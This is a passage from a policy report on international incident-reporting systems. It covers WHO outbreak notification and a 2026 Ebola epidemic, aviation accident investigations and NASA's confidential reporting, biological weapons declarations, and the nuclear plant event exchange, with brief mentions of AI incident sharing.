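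*Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* looked instead at reports of 111 outbreaks by informal sources and by formal ones, mainly health ministries and other official bodies. The informal source reported first in 70% of cases. Both results can be right, since a government may tell WHO in confidence before it tells the public, and the studies covered different sets of events.

Official reports followed informal ones by a median of only 1.26 days, and in 20 outbreaks the official report came at least a day earlier. For 61% of outbreaks, the first official and first informal reports contained the same information. In another 22%, the official report contained more, but the median wait for it was 6.78 days. Readers of a registry that accepts only official records may therefore wait a week for detail when a rough warning would have been enough to start preparing.

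A lag can be measured only for outbreaks that both governments and nongovernmental sources eventually report, so a comparison like this cannot show how many outbreaks a government concealed. It also cannot show whether governments are getting faster. In *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012) measured the time from the start of an outbreak to the first public report and found that governments became faster over the study period. The revised Regulations may have contributed, but so may better laboratories and communications.

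Governments' replies to WHO are less complete than the rules require. WHO obtained verification for eight of the 12 events in the Americas that it found through the media, after a median wait of 1.5 days and a maximum of 28. Its requests about the other four, first sent between October 2020 and January 2021, were still unanswered when PAHO wrote its report.

Twelve events are too few to say much about the world as a whole, but the global figures also show that many requests get no prompt reply. WHO sent 255 verification requests in 2025, and governments answered 61% of them within 24 hours, according to figures from WHO's annual report cited in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). That leaves about 100 requests without a reply in that time. Ramakrishnan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, complains that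 WHO did not reveal whether governments ever answered them. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for the same information in a statement to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states. The published figure does not distinguish governments that reply on the second day from those that never reply, although only the latter leave other countries without the information.

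Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, point out that outsiders know little about which events reach focal points and how staff there decide whether to notify WHO. Without a list of the events that staff considered but did not report, nobody can calculate how complete a country's notifications are, even if its health service is excellent.

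### The penalty for honesty

Uganda confirmed its first case in the 2026 epidemic on 15 May, the same day the DRC declared its outbreak. The patient was an elderly man who had come from the DRC, entered a private hospital in Uganda on 11 May and died three days later. When WHO published its first bulletin, Uganda had two confirmed cases, both imported from the DRC, and no known transmission within the country. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that on 17 May the director-general declared a public health emergency of international concern, the main form of international alert under the Regulations.

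The next day, the United States issued an order, initially for 30 days, barring entry to certain non-citizens who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan within the previous 21 days. CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026) explains the order by noting that people exposed to Ebola may travel before they have symptoms. Other governments followed with their own screening and restrictions, which Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) links to WHO's declaration.

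WHO had advised every country against such measures. In its view they come from fear, have no basis in science, and push travellers towards informal crossings where nobody checks them. WHO (2026) repeated the advice on 29 May and added that its staff were monitoring travel and trade measures and verifying them where necessary. WHO had no power to make any country withdraw a measure.

In June, the Ugandan newspaper Daily Monitor (2026) reported that the country's health officials felt other countries were penalising them for their transparency. A few days later, AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) noted that public health officials had broadly praised Uganda's response and that almost all of its 19 patients were Congolese nationals who had crossed the border.

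Uganda's outbreak ended with 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Fifteen of the patients had caught the virus in the DRC, and the last patient left hospital on 16 July, according to the tourism association ATTA (2026). Yet in August CDC's *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas* still listed restrictions on people who had recently been in Uganda. The cost of the restrictions to Uganda is hard to isolate, since the outbreak alone would have kept some visitors away. Uganda had itself limited travel from the DRC, as had Rwanda, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

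Critics of the notification duty can cite cases like this to argue that it asks governments to act against their own interests, and WHO cannot fine governments that fail to notify. Officials even have to consider the likely penalty when they apply the test, because a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions is one of the reasons to notify.

The usual reply is that silence gains a government little if journalists, doctors or neighbouring countries will reveal the outbreak anyway. A small calculation shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that reporting costs a country an amount L in lost travel and trade. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the outbreak with probability p, and the country then loses L plus an extra amount D for having hidden it. Silence is cheaper on average when

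p × (L + D) < L, or p < L / (L + D).

If discovered concealment adds a loss as large as the loss from reporting, a government gains by staying silent only when the chance of discovery is below one half. If it adds no loss, the government gains by staying silent unless discovery is certain. Outside sources are therefore not enough by themselves to deter concealment. Concealment also has to bring further harm, such as a larger outbreak at home, or harsher restrictions and less trust from other governments later.

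Helping countries that report outbreaks would also strengthen the incentive to report, but WHO has little to offer. Ramakrishnan cites $29.4 million released from its emergency fund in 2025 for 24 emergencies, an average of about $1.2 million each. That may be enough to pay for a response team, but not to cover a tourist industry's losses.

The events of May 2026 partly support the reply. If the DRC had hidden its outbreak, Uganda would still have found the virus in its own hospital and would have had to tell WHO within 24 hours. Staying silent does not guarantee that a country avoids restrictions either. The American order covered South Sudan, although WHO's May bulletins listed no cases there. The restrictions also did not stop Uganda from reporting further cases, at least in this epidemic.

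Outside reporting is the weakest check on governments where outsiders see as little as the government does. Reporters can't identify a virus that the local laboratory has missed, and they may not be able to reach patients in a conflict zone. Ituri had both problems. The DRC's authorities seem to have been slow to report the outbreak mainly because they had not recognised the disease, and reducing the harm a country suffers for reporting honestly would not have helped them recognise it.

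### Weak detection and unknown readers

In low-income countries, clinics and laboratories that are already short of equipment do much of the surveillance. By 27 May, laboratories had analysed 84% of the 774 samples from the Ebola epidemic, and more than 100 were on their way to Kinshasa or waiting there. Months later, many patients still never reached a treatment centre. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 264 of the 372 deaths since its previous bulletin happened in the community. It also describes a patient who travelled from the DRC through Uganda to Kenya. WHO learned of the case on 5 October, the day the patient died.

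Every country must assess each year how well it can detect and handle such events, and nearly all do. For 2023, 194 of the then 196 countries filed a self-assessment, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), and Ramakrishnan gives 191 of 197 for 2025. As with the biosafety treaty's national reports, governments file a scheduled form far more reliably than they report on a particular event. A self-assessment also carries little risk for them, because airlines don't cancel routes over a low score.

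Countries have tended to rate themselves generously. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared self-assessments with evaluations by teams that included independent foreign experts. It used 108 cases, from 93 countries, in which a country completed both in the same year between 2016 and 2023. On a scale of 0 to 100, where 20 points make one level of capacity, countries rated themselves 13 points higher on average than the teams did.

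| Income group | Paired assessments | Average excess of self-score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 11.5 points |
| Lower-middle | 34 | 16.9 points |
| Upper-middle | 18 | 15.0 points |
| High | 19 | 11.0 points |

Low-income countries were therefore no more likely to overrate themselves than rich ones. Countries of middling capacity overrated themselves the most. The excess was also more than 20 points for early warning surveillance, the skill that a notification system relies on most.

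The average excess fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023, when the difference remained statistically significant for only three of the 28 matched items, including how well the national focal point works. WHO had made the two questionnaires more alike in the meantime, which probably explains part of the improvement. Some countries may also have copied the joint team's marks into that year's self-assessment. WHO designed both tools, and its staff wrote the study. Only 22 pairs date from the last period, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

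Even an accurate score may not predict how well a country handles an outbreak. Earlier research found no clear link between either set of scores and how countries fared against COVID-19.

There is much less evidence about whether countries read the information they receive. At the end of 2023, 1,067 country-designated users, or about five per country, could log in to the Event Information Site. WHO's report does not break that number down by country income or show how often users logged in. Only half of the focal points updated their contact details that year, although the Regulations require countries to confirm them annually. An urgent message may therefore go unread because the official it was sent to has changed jobs.

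The site also shows only a selection of events. In 2025 WHO assessed 472 events and substantiated 396, but the site carried updates on 88 events in 33 countries. Some of those 88 may have begun in earlier years, so at most 22% of the substantiated events appeared there. A small ministry may welcome this filtering, but it then depends on WHO's judgement of what matters and on governments agreeing to share the information.

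The clearest signs of use come from the 2026 epidemic. After the confirmations on 15 May, Uganda sent response teams to official and informal crossings along its western border, and by the end it had traced more than 800 contacts. Only five people are known to have caught the virus inside the country. Uganda's own laboratory had found the first case, so the exchange doesn't fully explain this result, but officials knew which travellers to look for because the DRC's outbreak was public. The American government also acted on the information, imposing a travel ban that WHO had asked it not to impose.

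### What the amendments changed

The amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 require each country to have a National IHR Authority, which coordinates implementation of the Regulations across government. The focal point had often lacked that role because its formal task was to communicate with WHO. A country may assign both functions to one office, so a ministry with few staff can comply by giving its existing focal point a second title.

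Governments also created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, but rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that deserve a warning before they amount to an international emergency. WHO can still issue such warnings on its restricted site, but they lack a formal status that might prompt a finance minister to release money.

A new committee of member states is meant to help countries carry out the Regulations. It can consult and advise but cannot enforce them. The amendments also provide for a mechanism to coordinate money for countries that need to build up their systems, without setting up a new fund. Eleven countries, including the United States, Canada and Brazil, rejected the whole package, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve it first.

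There is little evidence so far that these changes have made notification faster or more complete. The amended rules applied for only about three and a half months of 2025, so the 61% reply rate mostly reflects the old system, and WHO had already reported delays in notification and verification for 2023. In the Ebola epidemic, an early test of the amended Regulations, WHO declared an emergency within two days of the laboratory result, but the disease had spread unrecognised for at least three weeks. Shortening that delay would take years of investment in clinics and laboratories as well as new coordinating offices.

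The amendments also did little to protect countries from being penalized for reporting outbreaks honestly. Negotiators considered several proposals to limit the travel and trade measures that other countries may add on their own, but kept only one change, which lets WHO's director-general help the countries concerned talk to each other.

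## Air accidents and near misses: the aviation reporting system

An airliner crash is much harder to overlook than a new virus, because relatives, air traffic controllers and journalists know about it within hours. Other countries seldom need a registry to learn that a crash has happened, but to learn why, they depend on a government to finish its investigation and publish the result. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed reports on only 63% of the accidents between 2019 and 2023.

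Aviation still has a reputation for learning from its failures, and Singapore has cited it as a model for sharing AI incident reports. That reputation rests on three separate arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty to investigate | The country where the accident happened | Accidents and serious incidents | The public, the other countries involved and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
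| Mandatory occurrence reporting | Pilots, controllers, engineers, airlines and airports | Lesser events on a legal list | The national regulator and, in Europe, a central repository |
| Confidential voluntary reporting | Anyone working in aviation | Mistakes, hazards and near misses | A body that cannot punish them, such as NASA in the United States |

### What the treaty requires

The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges countries to investigate accidents and share their findings. ICAO, the United Nations agency that looks after the Convention, sets out the detailed rules in Annex 13. The investigating country must send a preliminary report within 30 days. It must publish a final report as soon as possible and, in the wording that IATA, FSF and IFALPA quote, "if possible, within twelve months". If it needs longer, it must issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing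 progress and any safety problems found. An investigation can therefore last for years within the rules, as long as the country issues these statements.

The only purpose of air accident investigations is to prevent further accidents. Courts and regulators deal with blame separately, at least in principle. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative to take part, so an investigating country without its own laboratory can usually get help reading the flight recorders.

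### How many reports appear

IATA's 63% refers to 203 accidents, according to the summary of its annual safety report. Earlier shares were lower. In 2023 AirInsight reported that only 96 of the 214 accidents in the previous five years (45%) had a final report. Engineering News (2023) added that 31 of those reports came out within a year and 58 took one to three years. By 2025 the share was 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023, according to *Driving Safety*, a paper by the associations of airlines (IATA), aircraft manufacturers (ICCAIA) and pilots (IFALPA). Some of this improvement is due to timing. The 2023 count included accidents that were only months old, whereas IATA's latest count stops at the end of 2023 to give investigators time to finish.

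Countries are less thorough with near misses than with accidents. IFALPA's *Publication of Final Reports* (2025), a joint paper by the pilots' federation and six other organisations, includes serious incidents and finds completed reports for 160 of 448 events (36%).

Even published reports can be hard to find. An ICAO working group searched public websites for reports on 1,157 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016 and found 41% of them. A second group then asked the countries directly, and France and Singapore's *Research into the Reasons Why Final Reports Are Not Publicly Available* (2021) puts the new total at 724, or 63%. That is about 250 more, although countries may have published some of them in the meantime. ICAO's own online library held only about 400 of the reports in 2017.

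Missing reports also make the statistics worse. When IATA cannot classify an accident, often because nobody has published enough information, it puts the accident in a category called "other end state". African airlines have accounted for most of these cases since 2018, so analysts know least about what goes wrong in the region with the highest accident rate.

### Why reports are missing

The second working group asked countries why they had not published accident reports. Among 282 accidents that fell under the rules, 79 had a completed investigation but no public report, 50 had never been investigated, and 38 had an unfinished investigation. For the other 115, the country gave no reason or could not find one. The main explanation for not publishing finished reports was that national law did not require it.

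France and Singapore report that conspicuously few countries admitted to a high-level decision to withhold a report. From their own experience, the group's members had expected more, and they suspected that some governments had preferred not to say so. Political pressure is therefore probably more common than the survey suggests, but the survey cannot show by how much.

The shortage of skills and money is easier to document, because ICAO audits its members. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions and score each country by the share it meets satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* covers 2022 to 2024, when countries averaged 69% overall but only 56% on accident investigation, the lowest of the audit areas. ICAO found that:

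- 44% of countries had an independent investigation authority;
- fewer than 25% had a proper training programme for investigators;
- fewer than 49% had effective procedures for completing reports quickly and publishing them within 12 months;
- 28% had procedures for sending coded accident data to ICAO's database.

A study group of 47 experts from 18 countries and five international organisations supports ICAO's database, according to *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson, 2026), but they cannot make up for records that governments never send.

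IATA argues that improved safety has worsened the shortage, because many countries now have so few accidents that they have lost the ability to investigate them. Donors had the same trouble when they trained officials for the Biosafety Clearing-House in countries that had no decisions to file. Small countries are the worst affected. ICAO's March 2026 figures put the average overall audit score of the Pacific island states at 31%, with the Cook Islands at 4%, and its auditors had never visited Tuvalu or Kiribati.

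Poverty cannot explain every gap, however. China scores above 75% in the same audits, yet FlightGlobal noted in 2023 that investigators had not published a final report more than a year after a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed.

Prosecutors can also obstruct an investigation. Crew members have good reason to stay silent if a prosecutor can use what they tell a safety investigator. ICAO found that 41% of countries had measures to keep safety and criminal investigations apart, such as a formal agreement between investigators and the judicial authorities. More than half lacked the legal provisions or agreements needed to protect investigation records such as cockpit voice recordings.

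In March 2026 ICAO's governing council amended Annex 13 after several countries had halted investigations of suspected attacks on aircraft or handed them over entirely to other bodies. In such cases the investigating government may have an interest in the outcome. The new guidance suggests that such a government delegate the investigation to another country or a regional body, or invite ICAO to observe. These steps remain optional, and the guidance applies from November 2028.

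ACVFFI (2025), an international federation of associations of victims' families, wants ICAO to use its audits to monitor more strictly whether countries publish.

### Sharing investigators and chasing reports

A country that has one serious accident every ten years can hardly keep a full team of investigators busy. It can join a regional body or delegate the work to a neighbour, but ICAO still expects it to have its own authority, perhaps with one to three staff, to open the investigation.

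The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates accidents for several former Soviet republics, has the best record among the regional bodies with available figures. According to France and Singapore, it had long completed almost all of its investigations but kept the reports private because they contained details such as pilots' names. In 2006 it decided to publish, and almost all its reports have been public since. A member of the Committee supplied this information, but a separate count by IATA partly supports it. In that count, the Commonwealth of Independent States, which covers much of the same area, had the highest completion rate of any region, at 81%.

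The evidence from elsewhere is thinner. COCESNA, Central America's air navigation organisation, reports that its regional investigation group began helping El Salvador in October 2024 and took part in the country's ICAO audit in July 2025. Such help can improve a country's procedures and audit score before it leads to more reports. IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA have asked ICAO to review how well the regional bodies work and to support countries that cannot afford an investigation authority.

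In South America, ICAO's regional office took a simpler approach. From August 2025, it telephoned or visited every authority with an overdue report and published a list of accidents showing which reports were still missing. ICAO's *From Numbers to Data* (2026) counts published reports for 28 of 35 accidents since 2016. Reports exist for 12 of the 14 accidents (86%) between 2019 and 2023, the years IATA used. IATA's figure for Latin America and the Caribbean was 60%, but IATA covered a wider area and defined accidents differently.

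ICAO does not say how many reports were missing when the campaign began, so it is impossible to tell how many the calls produced. The list does show where help is needed, since three of the seven missing reports are Bolivian and date from 2018 and 2019. ICAO set up a 12-month project to finish four old investigations in Bolivia and Paraguay, with national investigators helping to write the reports. Two of the four are done. Such a campaign is possible because everyone knows which accidents happened, whereas the Biosafety Clearing-House has no list of the import decisions it is missing.

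### Events short of an accident

Most of what goes wrong in aviation never leads to an Annex 13 investigation. A bird hits an engine, two aircraft pass too close, or a mechanic finds a cracked part. National laws require aviation staff and companies to report many such events to their regulator, which may spot a pattern before anyone is hurt.

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 gives individuals 72 hours to report an event that the law lists as reportable, and their employer another 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority, which sends the record to the European Central Repository. When the European Commission proposed the regulation in 2012, it said that the repository's data were incomplete and of low quality, and that legal and organisational obstacles kept authorities from using them. The regulation made certain fields compulsory and required national authorities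 to check the data. It also gave aviation regulators and safety investigators across the EU full online access, and provided for a common method of rating risk. Online access removes one obstacle, but there is little public evidence of how often regulators open other countries' records or change anything because of them.

Outside Europe, many regulators have no comparable national database. ICAO found that 55% of countries had not set up an accident and incident database suitable for effective analysis, down from 60% in the previous audit period. Many countries that collect data publish statistics without analysing them further, and some do not share the data with the authority that could act on it.

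### How NASA protects the people who report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports the next year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

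1. The reporter describes the event on a form and writes their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA records the date of receipt. Two analysts screen the report, looking first for hazards that need an urgent warning.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a point, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous from the start.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
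5. Analysts remove the names of people and companies and make other identifying details vaguer. The public version gives the month, for example, and a six-hour block instead of the exact time.
6. NASA destroys the original. The edited report can then go into a database that anyone can search.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. A federal regulation forbids the FAA from using the report itself in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the event from another source, such as radar or a controller, its policy under Advisory Circular 00-46 is to waive the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who filed within ten days. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule.

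The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, cases that show a lack of competence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes such reports to the authorities with the name still attached. The FAA's promise also does not bind employers or foreign courts. The European regulation, by contrast, generally forbids employers to punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Safe-harbour proposals for AI developers would similarly offer leniency in exchange for information.

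NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, most of them from airline pilots. When analysts see a hazard, such as a misleading chart or confusing runway markings, they alert the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer, but they cannot order anyone to fix it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, in which pilots can read about one another's mistakes.

These reports cannot show how often something happens. Suppose pilots file 200 reports about one airport and 50 about another. If they report one event in five at the first and one in fifty at the second, the first had 1,000 events and the second had 2,500, despite having fewer reports. The waiver adds another bias, since pilots have more reason to file when they think a controller has noticed their mistake. NASA warns users that its numbers can show only the minimum number of events.

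The same caution applies to the airlines' own data. Reports of satellite-navigation spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft about its position, rose 193% between 2023 and 2025 in IATA's incident exchange. Spoofing has very likely become more common, but crews may also be better at recognising it and more inclined to report it.

The scheme would be difficult to copy in a small country. If one airline flies one type of aircraft to an airport twice a week, readers can identify the crew from a report even with the names removed.

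### Is flying safe because people report?

Airlines had 3.72 accidents per million flights in 2005 and 1.32 in 2025, a fall of about 65%. The true improvement is probably larger, because IATA counts accidents partly by the cost of the damage and has not raised its $1 million threshold for inflation. IATA credits safety management systems, technology, training and a strong safety culture for the improvement. Reporting contributes to all of these, so its own effect is hard to separate.

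IATA's figures allow a rough test of whether publishing accident reports makes a region safe. If it does, the regions that complete the most reports should have the fewest accidents.

| Region | Investigations completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
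| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Africa has the highest accident rate and the smallest share of completed reports, but there is no clear pattern among the other regions. North Asia has by far the lowest accident rate but only a middling share of completed reports, while the region that completes the largest share has the second-highest accident rate. Across all eight regions, the rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.07, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

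The comparison is limited because IATA groups accident rates by where the airline is registered, while the country where the accident happened is usually responsible for the report. More importantly, an airline in Seoul can learn from an American report. The table is therefore evidence against the idea that a region's own reports keep it safe, but it doesn't show how much airlines worldwide gain from all the reports together.

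Other differences between airlines are much larger. Turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million flights over the five years, compared with 0.98 for jets. Africa's many turboprop flights explain only part of its accident record, because African jets also had more than five times the world rate for jets. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* attributes a year without runway-incursion accidents to procedures, technology, communications and pilot awareness.

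The TWA crash prompted both the reporting scheme and an FAA requirement that large airliners carry a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. That makes it hard to treat reporting and technology as rival explanations. Investigators can identify the need for such a device, but manufacturers have to build it, airlines have to pay for it, and a regulator usually has to require it, so a country that copied only the reporting would gain much less.

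Regulators with few staff may find audits easier to use than accident reports. A regulator can use an audit when deciding how closely to inspect the airline it covers, but with a foreign accident report it first has to work out whether the same thing could happen at home. IATA handled about 6,000 requests for access to its safety audit reports in 2025, and 40 national aviation authorities use the audits to supplement their own oversight. Airlines that had passed the audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights that year, compared with 2.55 for the rest, although well-run airlines are also more likely to seek an audit.

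## Two closed exchanges: biological weapons declarations and nuclear plant events

Air accident investigators are supposed to publish what they find, but governments are warier of publishing details of their biological defence research or of how a reactor nearly lost its emergency power. Two long-running exchanges of such sensitive records restrict most of them to governments and approved specialists. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), states describe their laboratories and defence programmes to one another every year. Through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), countries share accounts of what has gone wrong at their nuclear power plants.

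More states file biological declarations than ever, but when the treaty's staff polled the officials who prepare them, only 7% said they regularly read other countries' declarations. The nuclear exchange receives about 80 reports a year, roughly a third of its peak, but coordinators from each member country meet every year to review the reports.

### What states declare about biology

The BWC has banned biological weapons since 1975. It has no inspectors, and negotiations on a binding system of checks collapsed in 2001. Its members had already agreed in 1986 on a weaker measure, a yearly exchange of information to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's work. The declarations, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, consist of six forms covering the previous calendar year and are due on 15 April.

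| Form | What the state describes |
|---|---|
| A | Research centres and laboratories, and biological defence programmes |
| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish their results |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes |
| G | Vaccine factories |

Members abolished form D in 2011. A cover page lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form.

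Most of this is an inventory. Only form B deals with events, and none of the forms covers test results. Readers use the inventory to judge whether a foreign laboratory is what its government says it is. In August 2025, for example, a delegate from Belarus said his country wanted to be sure a large new biotechnology park in Lithuania could not do work with military uses, and hoped Lithuania would describe the park in its declarations.

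The duty to file is political, and members disagree about whether that makes it voluntary. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts and found substantial support for both views. Some considered the declarations voluntary because the treaty doesn't mention them. Others argued that members had adopted them by consensus, just as they adopt decisions about budget contributions, and that a political commitment is still a commitment. Delegates repeated these positions in August 2025, according to *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), a report by CBW Events, a news service that covers the treaty's meetings. Several wanted to settle the matter by making the declarations mandatory.

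### More declarations, most of them restricted

Until 2021, fewer than half of the members filed declarations in any year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership. In its background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's four-person secretariat, reported another 108 by 12 September 2025 and expected a new record.

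The secretariat's chief told members that only 67 states met the 2025 deadline, up from 39 in 2020, according to an automatic transcript of the briefing (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Over the same period, the number of states that had never filed fell from 62 to 35. Sixty-three states had filed in each of the past six years.

The secretariat credits greater interest among members and its own outreach, which donors largely paid for. Since 2022 it had run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states. The effects of training on the Biosafety Clearing-House had faded where officials had nothing to file, but every official trained on these forms has a declaration due the next April. A state's first declaration takes the most work because someone has to find out which ministries and companies hold the information. Later declarations can start from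 the previous year's text. Shearer and colleagues found that, of 128 states that had first filed by 2020, 88 filed in at least half of the years that followed.

These gains may be fragile. In a poll at a workshop for national contact points in late 2024, 42% said they had worked on the declarations for only one or two years, and about half wanted guidance or substantial help. Many contact points lack the legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Bhutan told the 2025 meeting that small states lack sustained technical capacity, and that political will is not the main problem. The secretariat has warned that filing could fall again if donors stop paying.

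The count is also a poor measure of how much each state declares, because a state that sends one form adds as much to the total as a state that completes all six. The treaty sets no minimum, and Japan has encouraged newcomers to send whichever forms they can complete and add the rest in later years, which is a sensible way to start.

All members can read every declaration, but UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026), the United Nations website that stores them, makes a declaration public only if the state has agreed. Shearer and colleagues found that 31 of the 104 declarations for 2023 were public, excluding duplicates. The share had risen to about 35% by August 2025. Some of their interviewees suspected that governments had chosen restricted access years ago and never reconsidered it. The same governments often publish comparable details elsewhere, such as in the joint evaluations of their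 health systems.

States may file declarations in any of the six official UN languages, and most use English. Nobody translates the non-English declarations by hand, because one estimate put the cost at about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's budget. The secretariat added machine translation to the website in 2024, but according to Shearer and colleagues, it works only on public declarations because an outside company owns the software. Diplomats therefore can't use it to read restricted declarations in languages they don't know.

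### Who checks the declarations, and who reads them

The secretariat publishes statistics on who has filed. It has neither the staff nor the authority to analyse the declarations, so each government must do so itself. Several governments told Shearer and colleagues that they focus on declarations from neighbours, countries with similar programmes or countries they suspect. Interviewees also stressed that even well-resourced governments may be unable to give the declarations enough attention to use them fully.

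Many of the experts interviewed doubted that the declarations were complete and accurate. A state running an illegal weapons programme would be unlikely to declare it. Honest states also make mistakes, because they differ over what counts as biological defence or lack the staff to check their entries. There is no formal process for asking a government about a gap, and only a few delegations said they had privately raised questions with another government.

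The forms have changed little since 1991. Experts said that much risky research takes place outside the highest-security laboratories and may never appear in a declaration, and that anyone can find outbreak news and scientific papers online long before declarations are due in April. These are opinions, and the study did not check declarations against a second source. Most of the delegations interviewed came from states that file regularly, so there is less evidence about why some states never file.

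The 2024 poll gives the best available figures on whether people look at other states' declarations. About 60 of the roughly 90 people at the workshop answered the question.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 29% |
| Hardly | 30% |
| Sometimes | 34% |
| Regularly | 7% |

Seven per cent of 60 is about four people. The poll covered officials who prepare declarations, and it could understate readership because analysts in a defence ministry or an intelligence service may read them more. It could also overstate readership, because officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues at home. The website's traffic doesn't suggest that the poll missed many readers. From its relaunch in March 2024 to August 2025, the site had about 13,000 visitors and 34,000 page views, fewer than three pages per visitor, and some of those visitors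 had come to file declarations.

The declarations can still be useful to the governments that write them. Numerous delegations told Shearer and colleagues that gathering the information had shown them which laboratories they had, whom to call there and where their laws had gaps. Poorer countries also hoped that a declaration would attract partners or aid. These benefits may explain why filing has grown while reading has lagged, since a government can benefit even if nobody abroad reads its declaration.

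### How the nuclear exchange works

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, started an exchange of reports on nuclear plant events in 1978, and the IAEA opened it to its own members in 1983. Thirty-five countries now take part. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes the exchange's procedure.

Each country appoints a national coordinator, who decides whether an event is of international interest. The guidelines call for reports on events that mattered for safety or offer a lesson, including recurring faults and near misses. The IAEA wants near misses reported because attention to minor events can prevent serious ones. Reporting is voluntary, although a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, obliges its members to share important experience through existing channels.

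If the news is urgent, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month of the event. The main report follows and describes what happened, the causes and consequences, what the plant did about them and what others might learn. IAEA staff review the codes that make each report searchable, and the system emails users when a new report appears. Only people with a professional need to know receive a password.

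The coordinators meet once a year to review new reports and choose events for closer study. Experts from the two agencies hold a second annual meeting on unusual events, and a European Union centre in the Netherlands uses the reports to write studies of particular problems. A plant engineer who misses a report may therefore still learn of its lesson from a coordinator or one of these studies.

The agencies also release a public summary every few years. For the 2015–2017 edition, consultants met in July 2018 to sort all 246 reports from the period, and again in October to identify lessons. Human performance played a part in 153 of the events (62%).

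One of their findings is that experienced mechanics often rely less on written maintenance procedures and work around small errors in them, while newcomers follow the procedures as written, including the errors. A plant may therefore discover that a procedure is faulty only after the mechanics who knew how to correct it have retired. This pattern is easier to see across many plants than in one plant's records.

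### How many reports arrive, and from whom

The agencies' yearly counts show that countries report about half as many events as they did in the 1980s.

| Period | Average reports a year |
|---|---|
| 1981–1989 | 168 |
| 1990–1999 | 129 |
| 2000–2009 | 76 |
| 2010–2018 | 83 |

The highest annual count was 231 in 1985, and the lowest was 63 in 2002. NEA (2019) gives 342 events for the three years to June 1999, almost 100 more than the consultants had to read for 2015–2017. The counts may have fallen because plants became safer, coordinators became more selective, or countries lost interest. The counts can't show which explanation is right, and NEA and IAEA warn against using them to judge safety. One advantage of a modest number of reports is that a small group of experts can read them all.

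The 35 member countries file about 82 reports a year, an average of 2.3 each. The agencies deliberately avoid comparing countries in the summary, so a member that files nothing faces no public embarrassment. The average is also a poor measure of diligence, because countries have different numbers of reactors. The United States has more than ninety, while Armenia, the Netherlands and Slovenia have one each, so an even spread of reports would suggest that some countries were withholding reports.

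Outsiders also cannot calculate how complete the database is. An event belongs in it if the coordinator thinks the event is of international interest, so the number of missing reports depends on a judgement that the coordinator does not have to explain. Comparing the database with regulators' own event lists would help, but only someone with a password could do it.

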